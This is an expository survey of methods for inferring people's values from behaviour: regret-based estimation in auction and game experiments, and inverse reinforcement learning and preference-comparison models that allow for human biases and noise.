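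An observer who assumes that everyone keeps regret low will mistake this overbidding for a higher value. This happened when Nisan and Noti hid the assigned values and estimated them from the last 750 auctions. The table gives the root mean square of the percentage errors, an average that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Payment rule | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Least regret | 23.37% |
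| VCG | Equilibrium: the average bid is the value | 23.38% |
| GSP | Least regret | 25.51% |
| GSP | Equilibrium: each bidder best-responds to the spread of rival bids | 28.94% |
| GSP | Equilibrium: the one that gives the same prices as VCG | 30.60% |

Nisan and Noti conclude that the regret method was at least as accurate as the equilibrium methods. The results were practically identical under VCG. Under GSP, the regret method's advantage was statistically significant only over the last method in the table, which fitted the data badly. Only 13.3% of the auctions met that method's equilibrium conditions before Nisan and Noti adjusted the bids.

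None of these methods was very accurate, however. Ignoring the bids and guessing 33 coins for everybody would have given an error of about 30.7%. That guess requires knowing the middle of the range, which the methods did not use, but it shows how little information some of them extracted about GSP bidders' values.

The errors were largest for the people with the most regret. Under VCG, both methods were off by around 40% for the lowest value and about 13% for the highest. Under GSP, the regret method estimated the lowest value at 137% of its true level on average, or about 29 coins instead of 21. The equilibrium methods also overestimated the three lowest values, so the overbidding distorted the estimates from every method that assumed people were sensibly pursuing their own profit.

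Nisan and Noti tried three corrections. First, they averaged each VCG bidder's regret estimate with the bidder's average bid, which reduced the error slightly, to 21.73%. Second, they adjusted GSP estimates for the position a bidder usually won, for example dividing them by 1.37 for bidders who usually came last. This reduced the errors significantly, but they had calculated the 1.37 from the true values, so they regard the improvement as an upper limit on what such a correction could achieve. Third, they averaged all the candidate values, giving more weight to those with less regret. This also reduced the errors significantly, and it used only the observed bids.

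### Quantal regret

A companion paper, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017), develops this weighted average into a separate method. It assumes that people are more likely to behave in ways that give them low regret, but do not minimize it exactly.

```
estimate = [ sum of v × exp(-λ regret(v)) ] / [ sum of exp(-λ regret(v)) ]
```

Both sums run over all the candidate values, and regret is the average per round. When *λ* is 0, the estimate is the plain average of the candidates. As *λ* grows, the estimate approaches the candidate with the least regret. In the toy auction, the average regrets for the values 5, 10 and 20 are 0.5, 0.25 and 1.25. With a *λ* of 4, their weights are about 27%, 72% and 1%, and the estimate is 8.8.

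The formula resembles the one for QRE, but *λ* applies to the regret of a whole sequence of actions, and the players don't need correct beliefs. Nisan and Noti justify it with Bayes' rule, assuming that the probability of a sequence falls exponentially with its regret. They must also assume that a scaling constant doesn't depend on the person's value, and they admit that this is not a realistic model of behavior.

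Nisan and Noti tested the method on their auctions and on an experiment that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura published in 2008. In that experiment, people played two-player games for 200 rounds, and each player had two actions. This table shows Player 1's payoffs in one of the games and how often each outcome occurred in one session. Player 1 chooses the row, and *x* is the payoff that Nisan and Noti hid.

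| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | *x* (7%) | 0 (4%) |
| Down | 9 (61%) | 10 (28%) |

In equilibrium, Player 2 must choose Left just often enough to make Player 1 indifferent between Up and Down. Player 2 chose Left 68% of the time, so 0.68*x* must equal 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 10, which makes *x* about 13.7. This calculation doesn't use Player 1's own choices, even though Player 1 chose Down 89% of the time, which suggests that Down was clearly better.

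Among whole-number values of *x*, 13 gives Player 1 the least average regret. But regret rises much faster above 13 than below it. It is 0.33 at *x* = 10 and 1.47 at *x* = 16. Quantal regret therefore gives more weight to the lower values, and with a *λ* of 3 it estimates 10.2, compared with the true payoff of 10.

Nisan and Noti repeated this for all eight payoffs in each of 108 sessions, covering 12 games. The next table shows the root-mean-square errors, in payoff units for the games and in coins for the auctions. The percentages in parentheses are hit rates, the share of estimates within 3 units (games) or 6 coins (auctions) of the true value. The auction figures use all 1,500 rounds and absolute errors, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier percentages.

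| Data | Nash equilibrium | Least regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two games | 3.41 (69%) | 3.25 (75%) | 2.29 (82%) |
| VCG auctions | 6.46 (62%) | 6.26 (63%) | 4.22 (82%) |
| GSP auctions | 9.73 and 9.87 (48% and 42%) | 8.02 (57%) | 5.09 (82%) |

Quantal regret was significantly more accurate than the other methods in all three data sets. Least regret had a small advantage over equilibrium in the two-by-two games, but only because of rounding. The two methods give the same answer in such games if the candidates can be any number, and the difference disappeared when Nisan and Noti tried candidates 0.001 apart. Assuming low regret instead of equilibrium therefore made no real difference in these games, and the improvement came from treating low regret as a tendency.

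Part of this improvement may come from averaging rather than from a better model of human behavior. A weighted average of all the candidates pulls extreme estimates toward the middle of the range, which reduces large errors when the true values lie near the middle. In the auctions, the candidates ran from 1 to 60 coins, and the true values averaged 33. Guessing 33 for everyone would have had an error of about 8.5 coins and a hit rate of 60%, better than both equilibrium methods under GSP. Quantal regret did much better than this guess, so it must have extracted information from the bids. But Nisan and Noti did not average the equilibrium estimates over a range in the same way, so we can't tell how much of quantal regret's advantage over the equilibrium methods comes from averaging.

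Quantal regret still worked well when Nisan and Noti allowed a much wider range of payoffs than the experiment had used, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a well-chosen range. But it was less accurate than least regret when they combined evidence from both players, which they could do in six of the games because the players' payoffs always added up to the same amount. The error then fell to 1.66 for least regret and 1.94 for quantal regret, compared with 2.35 for equilibrium. Averaging helps less when better data make the estimates more precise.

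### Behavioral equilibrium models

Nash equilibrium is a weak baseline for comparison because people often depart from it. In *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, Noti (2021) compared quantal regret with four models that still assume stable behavior but allow for human limitations. She used each model to estimate the hidden payoff that would best explain the observed choices.

One of the four was QRE, and the other three describe how people respond to past play. In action-sampling equilibrium, each player remembers a small sample of the opponent's past actions and chooses the best reply to it. In payoff-sampling equilibrium, each player samples the payoffs from each action and chooses the action with the highest total. In impulse-balance equilibrium, a player who sees that the other action would have given a higher payoff feels an impulse toward it. Losses count double in these impulses,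 and the impulses in each direction balance out over time.

These models use the player's own choices, which the Nash method ignores. In the game with the hidden payoff *x*, Player 1 chose Up 11% of the time. Under QRE, the difference in expected payoff between Up and Down is ln(0.11/0.89)/*λ*. With the *λ* of 1.05 that Noti used, Up was worth about 2 less than Down, so *x* is about 10.8. This is much closer to the true value of 10 than the Nash estimate of 13.7.

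Noti used the same 108 sessions as Nisan and Noti, with finer candidate values.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Average error | Within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81.1% |
| Action-sampling equilibrium | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85.4% |
| Payoff-sampling equilibrium | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85.0% |
| Impulse-balance equilibrium | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82.1% |
| QRE | 2.82 | 2.25 | 82.5% |
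| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 68.9% |

Every behavioral model had a significantly lower root-mean-square error than Nash equilibrium. Quantal regret had the lowest error, but its advantage over the behavioral models was significant only for impulse balance. All four behavioral models had higher hit rates than quantal regret, often coming very close to the true payoff, but they also made more large errors. An auctioneer who would lose a lot from one very inaccurate estimate might prefer quantal regret, while someone who wants most individual estimates to be close might prefer action sampling.

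The comparison favors the behavioral models in one respect. Three of them have a parameter, such as the size of the sample a player remembers, and Noti took the values from earlier research that had fitted them to these same games with the true payoffs known. For quantal regret, she set *λ* by a rule of thumb, and choosing it for each game from the data on the other 11 did not change the ranking. Quantal regret might have a larger lead in a new game, where nobody has already fitted the behavioral parameters. It is also more practical, because the same procedure works for auctions and games, while each behavioral model needs its own derivation.

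However, action-sampling equilibrium doesn't involve regret and does almost as well as the regret-based methods, so these results don't show that regret is what makes a method accurate. None of the more accurate methods treats every choice as an exact best response.

### Real advertisers and newer research

In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) applied quantal regret to thousands of advertisers on Bing, using two weeks of auctions for 13 popular search terms. When they estimated each advertiser's value separately for each day, the quantal-regret estimates varied less than the least-regret estimates. They then combined the estimated values with several learning rules to predict future bids. These learning models predicted better than a model in which advertisers always best-respond to the latest competition. The learning models did about as well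 as machine-learning methods in stable conditions and significantly better when the market changed.

The true values were again unknown, so this is evidence about predicting bids, not about recovering values. Predictions improved when Noti and Syrgkanis assumed that advertisers also value being seen, whether or not anyone clicks. This suggests that the original estimates, which allowed only for a value per click, counted some of the value of being seen as value for clicks. Regret-based methods, like equilibrium methods, can find only the kinds of value that the observer includes in the formula.

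More recent work extends these methods. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) infers advertisers' values from a learning model instead of equilibrium conditions. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), an outside party offers payments that change the game and learns what the players want from their responses. The players can use any learning rule with vanishing regret. Other researchers still rely on equilibrium. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) looks for the values that make observed actions consistent with an equilibrium, and *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) describes an exact or approximate equilibrium as the central assumption of most inverse game theory. Tests against known human values still seem to rest mainly on the two experiments that Nisan and Noti used.

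### Inference with iterated regret minimization

No published study appears to infer people's values by assuming that they follow iterated regret minimization. Goeree and Holt's matching pennies games give some idea of how this might work. Suppose an observer knows every payoff except *x*, Player 1's payoff for matching on a. The actual value of *x* was 320 in one version and 44 in the other.

Player 1's largest regret is 40 for choosing a and *x* − 40 for choosing b, provided *x* is at least 40. A player who minimizes this regret therefore chooses a if *x* is above 80 and b if it is below 80. Nearly everyone in that role chose a in the first version and b in the second, so the observer would correctly infer that *x* was above 80 in the first and below 80 in the second. But he would learn nothing more about *x*. In the first version, 81 would fit the choices as well as 320 does.

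The equilibrium method uses how often Player 2 chose each action to estimate *x* as a single number. In the first version, Player 2 chose b 84% of the time, which would make Player 1 indifferent if *x* were 250. In the second, Player 2 chose a 80% of the time, which implies an *x* of 50. These estimates are reasonably close to the true values of 320 and 44, even though equilibrium predicts Player 1's choices badly. A model can therefore be wrong about how a person chooses and still give a useful estimate of that person's payoff.

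An observer who assumed regret minimization could narrow the range of *x* by changing the other payoffs and seeing when Player 1 switches. For example, if matching on b paid 200 instead of 80, Player 1 would choose a only if *x* were above 200. With enough such games, the observer could determine *x* precisely for someone who followed the rule. García-Pola's experiment found nobody who followed it systematically, so researchers using this method would first have to find such people.

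## Does modelling human irrationality improve reward learning outside games?

In the auction and matrix-game experiments, the most accurate estimates came from methods that allowed for people sometimes choosing badly. Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem for a person acting alone. They call it inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from the behavior of someone pursuing it. Even without an opponent to misjudge, the person may plan badly, give in to temptation or hold false beliefs about the world.

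Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which has states, such as places on a map, and actions, such as moving north. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and a discount factor sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The observer typically knows everything about the task except the reward function.

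In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. One is to make a machine imitate a skilled driver, for example, in which case the reward function can be wrong about the driver's aims as long as the machine drives well. The other is to learn what the driver values, which requires the reward function itself to be right.

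### The Boltzmann model

Many methods assume that people are Boltzmann rational, so that better options are exponentially more likely.

```
P(a) = exp[β Q(a)] / (sum of exp[β Q(b)] over all actions b)
```

*Q*(*a*) is the total reward a person can expect from taking action *a*, including later rewards, and *β* measures how reliably they choose the better action. This is the logit formula from quantal response equilibrium, but with no other players affecting the payoffs.

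For example, suppose a commuter can take the bus or cycle, and the bus is worth 2 units more to him. If *β* is 1, he takes the bus 88% of the time. If *β* is 0.5, he takes it 73% of the time, and if *β* is 0, he chooses at random.

An observer can use the formula in reverse to infer the commuter's values from the trips. Suppose she knows that *β* is 1 and thinks it equally likely that the commuter values the bus 2 units more than cycling or 2 units less. After seeing one bus trip, she puts the probability that the commuter values the bus more at 88%. After four bus trips and one bicycle trip, she puts it at 99.8% and treats the bicycle trip as a random lapse.

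That is reasonable if his lapses are random. But if he would rather cycle and keeps oversleeping, each new bus trip makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

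### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and his colleagues built a model that allows for two systematic problems, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that.

```
discounted value = value / (1 + k × delay)
```

If *k* is 1 and delays are in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person takes $100 now. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. A naive planner doesn't foresee this change, while a sophisticated planner does and may take a longer route to avoid temptation.

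A simplified version of their example shows what an observer can learn from a naive planner. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café five steps away. After three steps she reaches a donut shop and eats there. Another branch of the same shop was two steps from where she started, in a different direction. If donuts are worth 8 to her and *k* is 1, the nearer branch had a discounted value of 8/3 at the start. She walked toward the café instead, so its discounted value, one sixth of its full value, must have been higher, which means the café is worth more than 16. At the door of the donut shop, with the café still two steps away, she preferred 8 now to a third of the café's value, so the café is worth less than 24.

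An observer who only noted where she ate would conclude that she prefers donuts, but one with the right model would conclude that she values the café two to three times as much. The range depends on *k*. If *k* is 3, it is between about 2.3 and 7 times.

Evans and his colleagues' model estimates the person's values, beliefs, discounting and randomness together. They applied it to a fictional diner who ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

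They then asked 50 people to judge the same three episodes, and 54% said that the diner preferred the café. That is too close to half to show that most people would agree. Their other experiments give better evidence that people consider temptation and false beliefs when explaining choices. In one, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the diner liked the café rated explanations for one of two walks. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the diner gave in to temptation or avoided it. Other participants, who had no such evidence and did not know how well informed the diner was, more often mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer donut shop was open. But a fictional diner has no true preferences to check against, so these experiments show only which inferences people find natural.

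In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested such inferences on many more choices. In one experiment, participants ranked 47 choices between sets of items by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. A model that applied Bayes' rule to the Boltzmann formula made predictions in line with their rankings.

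Two of the 47 choices show how the model works. Suppose the items are candies and each is worth 1, except that X might be worth 3. Someone who can take one candy from X, A, B, C and D chooses X 20% of the time if it is worth 1 and 65% of the time if it is worth 3, so choosing X is good evidence of a preference for it. Someone who can take either X, A, B and C together or D alone takes the four candies 95% of the time if X is worth 1 and 99% of the time if it is worth 3, so taking them is almost no evidence of a preference for X. In another experiment, Jern and his colleagues found that participants did not expect people to maximize their utility perfectly. As with the fictional diner, the results show how people judge others, not how accurate those judgments are.

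### Why biased behavior can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the observer knows how the person's choices go wrong.

Chan and his colleagues used only simulated people. A rational planner values each state at the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action offers. They changed one part of this calculation at a time to produce random error, short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion, an illusion of control and other biases. The simulated people then acted in 20 randomly generated tasks, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew each person's exact bias used Bayes' rule to infer the reward function.

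With 30 observed steps, every type of bias except the tested version of loss aversion had at least one setting that led to more accurate inference than rational behavior did. Other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The comparison used the best setting for each bias, so it shows only that irrationality can help inference.

A simulated driving task shows why modelling irrationality can help. A driver had to merge into traffic, and the observer considered four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver valued speed. The table converts the reported accuracy scores into the geometric mean of the probabilities the observer assigned to the true reward function.

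| How many steps ahead the driver planned | Probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

Guessing would also give 25%. The drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they valued, so their behavior revealed almost nothing about their values. If the short-sighted drivers cared enough about speed, they left the road to overtake. Otherwise they merged normally.

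Random error can be informative too. As in quantal response equilibrium, an observer who knows *β* can infer how much better one option is than another from how often a person makes a mistake. Chan and his colleagues proved that in some problems an observer can fully recover the reward function from Boltzmann behavior but learn nothing about it from rational behavior.

Uncertainty about the world can have a similar effect. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that people's preferences are easier to identify from yes-or-no decisions when the right answer is less certain. Suppose a doctor treats patients when their chance of having a disease is above 20%. At that threshold, a patient is four times as likely to be healthy as sick, so she must regard a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every patient were obviously sick or obviously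 healthy, we could learn nothing about this tradeoff from her decisions.

### What happens when the model is wrong

The benefit of irrational behavior for inferring rewards depends on modeling it correctly. When Chan and his colleagues had an observer assume that people with other biases were Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were often so poor that it would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its initial probabilities. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for him to consider. The observer wrongly concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one, or more.

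An approximately correct model of a person's bias was often good enough. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of mistaking a person who gives future rewards less weight for one who plans only a few steps ahead, or the reverse. These results are encouraging, but real people have several biases at once, and the observer doesn't know which ones.

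An observer could try to learn the biases from data instead. Behavior alone can't separate a person's reward function from their decision procedure, so in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. For one method, they also assumed that the observer already knew the person's reward function in some tasks. For the other, they assumed that the person was close to optimal, trained a neural network to plan optimally, and then adjusted it to fit the person's behavior.

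They tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, with 8,000 demonstrations for each kind. The table gives the reward obtained by acting on the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The results in every column except the last come from using a neural network to model the person's planning.

| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn bias, some rewards known | Learn bias, no rewards known | Near-optimal model, exact planning |
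|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive discounter with Boltzmann noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the bias was better on average than assuming a fixed model. But Shah and his colleagues concluded that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit, because for an optimal person, replacing the network with exact planning raised the score from under 90% to 98.1%.

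The table also suggests that ignoring random error did far more damage than ignoring temptation. With exact planning, an observer who assumed near-optimal behavior obtained 96.1% of the reward when learning from a naive discounter, but only 8.7% when learning from someone whose choices were merely noisy. Shah and his colleagues suggest that this is because even a biased person usually ends up at the best location in these grids, and an observer who identifies that location can do nearly as well as possible by going there and staying. Bias might do more damage in tasks where temptation permanently keeps people from what they value most.

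The assumption of near-optimality was essential. Without the initial training on optimal behavior, the method that learned the bias with no known rewards obtained only 2.6% of the maximum reward on average. Yet when the person was optimal, the version without this training predicted moves in new grids better than the version with it, getting 72.4% correct instead of 63.6%. Choosing between them by predictive accuracy would therefore have favored the version that had learned almost nothing about the person's values.

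Allowing for a bias isn't always safer, either. Shah and his colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

### How accurate the model needs to be

No model of human behavior will be exactly right, and even small errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. A person's behavior can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model while the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half of its largest possible value.

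In the proof, the person's behavior changes only at the exact actions the observer sees. For example, a driver might be very likely to turn the wheel by exactly 12.3 degrees but not by 12.2 or 12.4. If the range of favored angles is narrow enough, it hardly affects her overall behavior, yet it can completely change what the observed turns imply about her values. Hong and his colleagues think such behavior is unlikely in practice.

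They proved a more reassuring result for people whose behavior responds smoothly to their values. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, valuing chocolate even more should never make them switch to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition,

```
average squared error in the inferred reward  ≤  (2/c) × average divergence
```

Divergence measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the person's, and is zero when they match. The constant *c* is larger when behavior responds more strongly to values. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the maximum error it allows requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

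The guarantee can be too weak to be useful. Hong and his colleagues also bound the divergence that results from assuming the wrong discount factor. Suppose there are four actions, rewards are at most 1, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the person's is 0.95. Their upper bound is then 640. But the divergence can't exceed about 4.6 anyway if the model gives every action a probability of at least 1%.

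Hong and his colleagues' simulations were more encouraging than the formula. In small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad, small errors in the assumed model of the player led to small errors in the inferred rewards. The researchers also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, and the observer had to infer the pad's location from this behavior. The inferred location became more accurate as the researchers changed the assumed model from a near-optimal player to the imitation of the real players.

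Unlike most of these studies, this one has evidence from human behavior with a known goal. But every change to the model moved it directly toward how the real players behaved. A researcher who doesn't already know the right answer may correct one bias and introduce another, and the experiment doesn't show what happens then.

Skalse and Abate studied when an observer with unlimited data is certain to infer a reward function that makes exactly the right policies optimal, whatever the person's values are. This is a stricter standard than a small average error. They proved that an observer who assumes optimal behavior has no such guarantee if the assumption is wrong in any way. But an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality has the guarantee as long as the person takes every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often in every state.

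This guarantee covers only what is best, so the observer can still rank the alternatives wrongly. Suppose three options are worth 5, 4 and 0 to someone who chooses them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly identifies the best option but ranks the worst one second. The observer's whole ranking of policies is right only if the person really is Boltzmann rational, though the observer may have the wrong value of *β*.

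None of the standard models is guaranteed to work if the observer is wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities. For example, suppose someone is indifferent between a meal today, worth 10 to her, and a concert next week. If she values rewards half as much when they are a week away, the concert is worth 20 to her. An observer who assumes a weekly discount factor of 0.9 would infer that it is worth about 11. If both the concert and something worth 15 to her were available today, he would wrongly choose the second for her. Skalse and Abate were surprised by how much the discount factor matters, because researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily.

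These results don't contradict those of Hong and his colleagues, because Skalse and Abate required exactly the right set of optimal policies for every possible reward function. They expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct result. They proposed measuring the distance between reward functions instead, and their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how large the errors are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers wrong models together with the ambiguity that remains when the model is right. All of this work is mathematical, so it doesn't measure how far real people depart from the models.

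### Regret in comparisons of behavior

Observers can also learn what people value by asking them to compare examples of behavior. For instance, a person watches two short clips of a robot and says which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback infers a reward function from many such comparisons, then trains a machine to maximize it. Developers have trained language models the same way, with people comparing written responses.

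Most of this work up to 2022 assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards during the clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people instead prefer the clip with less regret.

```
regret of a step  =  V(state) - Q(state, action)
regret of a clip  =  sum of the regrets of its steps
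P(prefers clip 1) =  1 / (1 + exp[regret of clip 1 - regret of clip 2])
```

*V* is the expected total reward from a state if every choice from then on is optimal. *Q* is the expected total reward from that state if the next action is the one in the clip and every choice after it is optimal. A clip that contains only optimal actions therefore has no regret.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal, and people choose between two clips of it. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each half the time. But the robot has to reverse each step away later, so each one leaves it 2 points worse off than the best action would. The clip of the robot moving away therefore has a regret of 4, while the other has a regret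 of 0, and the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the clip of it moving toward the goal.

Knox and colleagues' regret differs from minimax regret because it uses probabilities. Suppose a gamble wins 11 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 10, while declining it pays 0. The gamble loses 1.6 on average, so gambling has a regret of 1.6 under their definition and declining has none. Minimax regret ignores the probabilities and uses only the largest regret each choice could bring. This is 10 for gambling, if the gamble loses, and 11 for declining, if it would have won, so a minimax player gambles. Knox and colleagues' regret also differs from external regret, which compares a whole series of choices with the best single action repeated throughout.

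The regret and partial-return models also make different predictions about the gamble. If one clip shows somebody gambling and winning and the other shows somebody declining, the partial-return model predicts that nearly everyone will prefer the win. The regret model predicts that 83% will prefer the clip in which the person declined, because gambling was a bad decision that happened to turn out well.

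Knox and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model, an observer can find a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Comparisons that follow the partial return model don't always allow this. If the robot gained 1 point per step instead of losing 1, it would do best to avoid the goal forever. But for clips of equal length, this change adds the same amount to both partial returns, so the comparisons stay the same and an observer can't tell from them whether the robot should seek the goal or avoid it.

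They also tested the models on real people, using comparisons collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk. People compared clips of a delivery vehicle moving on a grid. The vehicle gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 for crossing most squares. The regret model predicted people's preferences better than partial return did, and the reward functions inferred with it led to driving that scored higher on the task's own point system.

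The experiment used a task without random outcomes, so it did not show whether people prefer good decisions to lucky ones. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by the decision or by its outcome, depending on their training and how the experimenter asks. The regret model also assumes that people can recognize the best action. That is plausible for a vehicle on a small grid, but less so for a chess position or a long legal argument.

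*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people compare clips by regret but the observer assumes partial return. In the robot example, the observer would infer a reward of 0 for each step toward the goal and −2 for each step away, when the true reward is −1 for every step. A robot trained on the inferred rewards would still take a shortest route. But if a new wall forced the robot to move away from the goal to get around it, the inferred rewards would penalize the necessary steps, while the true rewards would still favor the shortest route.
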